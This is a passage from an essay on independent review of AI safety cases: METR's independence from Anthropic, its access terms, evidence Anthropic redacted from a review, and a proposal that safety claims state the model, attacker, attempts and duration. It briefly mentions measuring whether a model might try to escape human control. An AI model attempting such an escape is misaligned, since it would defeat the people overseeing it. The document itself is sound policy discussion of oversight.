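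The independence of reviewers is a separate problem. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR from assessing Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there. METR's published reviews suggest that it doesn't simply approve whatever it sees, but they don't resolve the problem of authority, because Anthropic can keep a model on sale even if METR calls the argument for its safety inadequate.

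The terms of access have improved, though. Anthropic had the right to veto the May review and the October one on misalignment, but did not use it. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), since 15 October 2026 six METR staff have had almost the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, along with work computers and office space, and Anthropic cannot veto the analysis they publish. The two parties negotiated these terms faster than a standards committee could have, but they can undo them just as quickly, which is a good reason to put minimum terms in a standard.

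Even without a veto, a developer can keep readers from checking a review. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster, which may be a legitimate concern for safety as well as profit. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and a standard could require every reviewer to do the same.

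Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the discussion of verifying safety cases has started too early. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that companies' claims are too vague to confirm or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She would rather have outside investigators gather new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge the investigators too.

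This is a strong objection to a standard that certifies a safety case as sufficient, but a weaker one to a standard for how to write the case, because the format could make vague claims harder to submit. An investigator can't easily check a claim like "the risk is low". But if a developer has to state the model, the attacker, the number of attempts and the length of time, the investigator can rerun the test and find out whether the claim is wrong.
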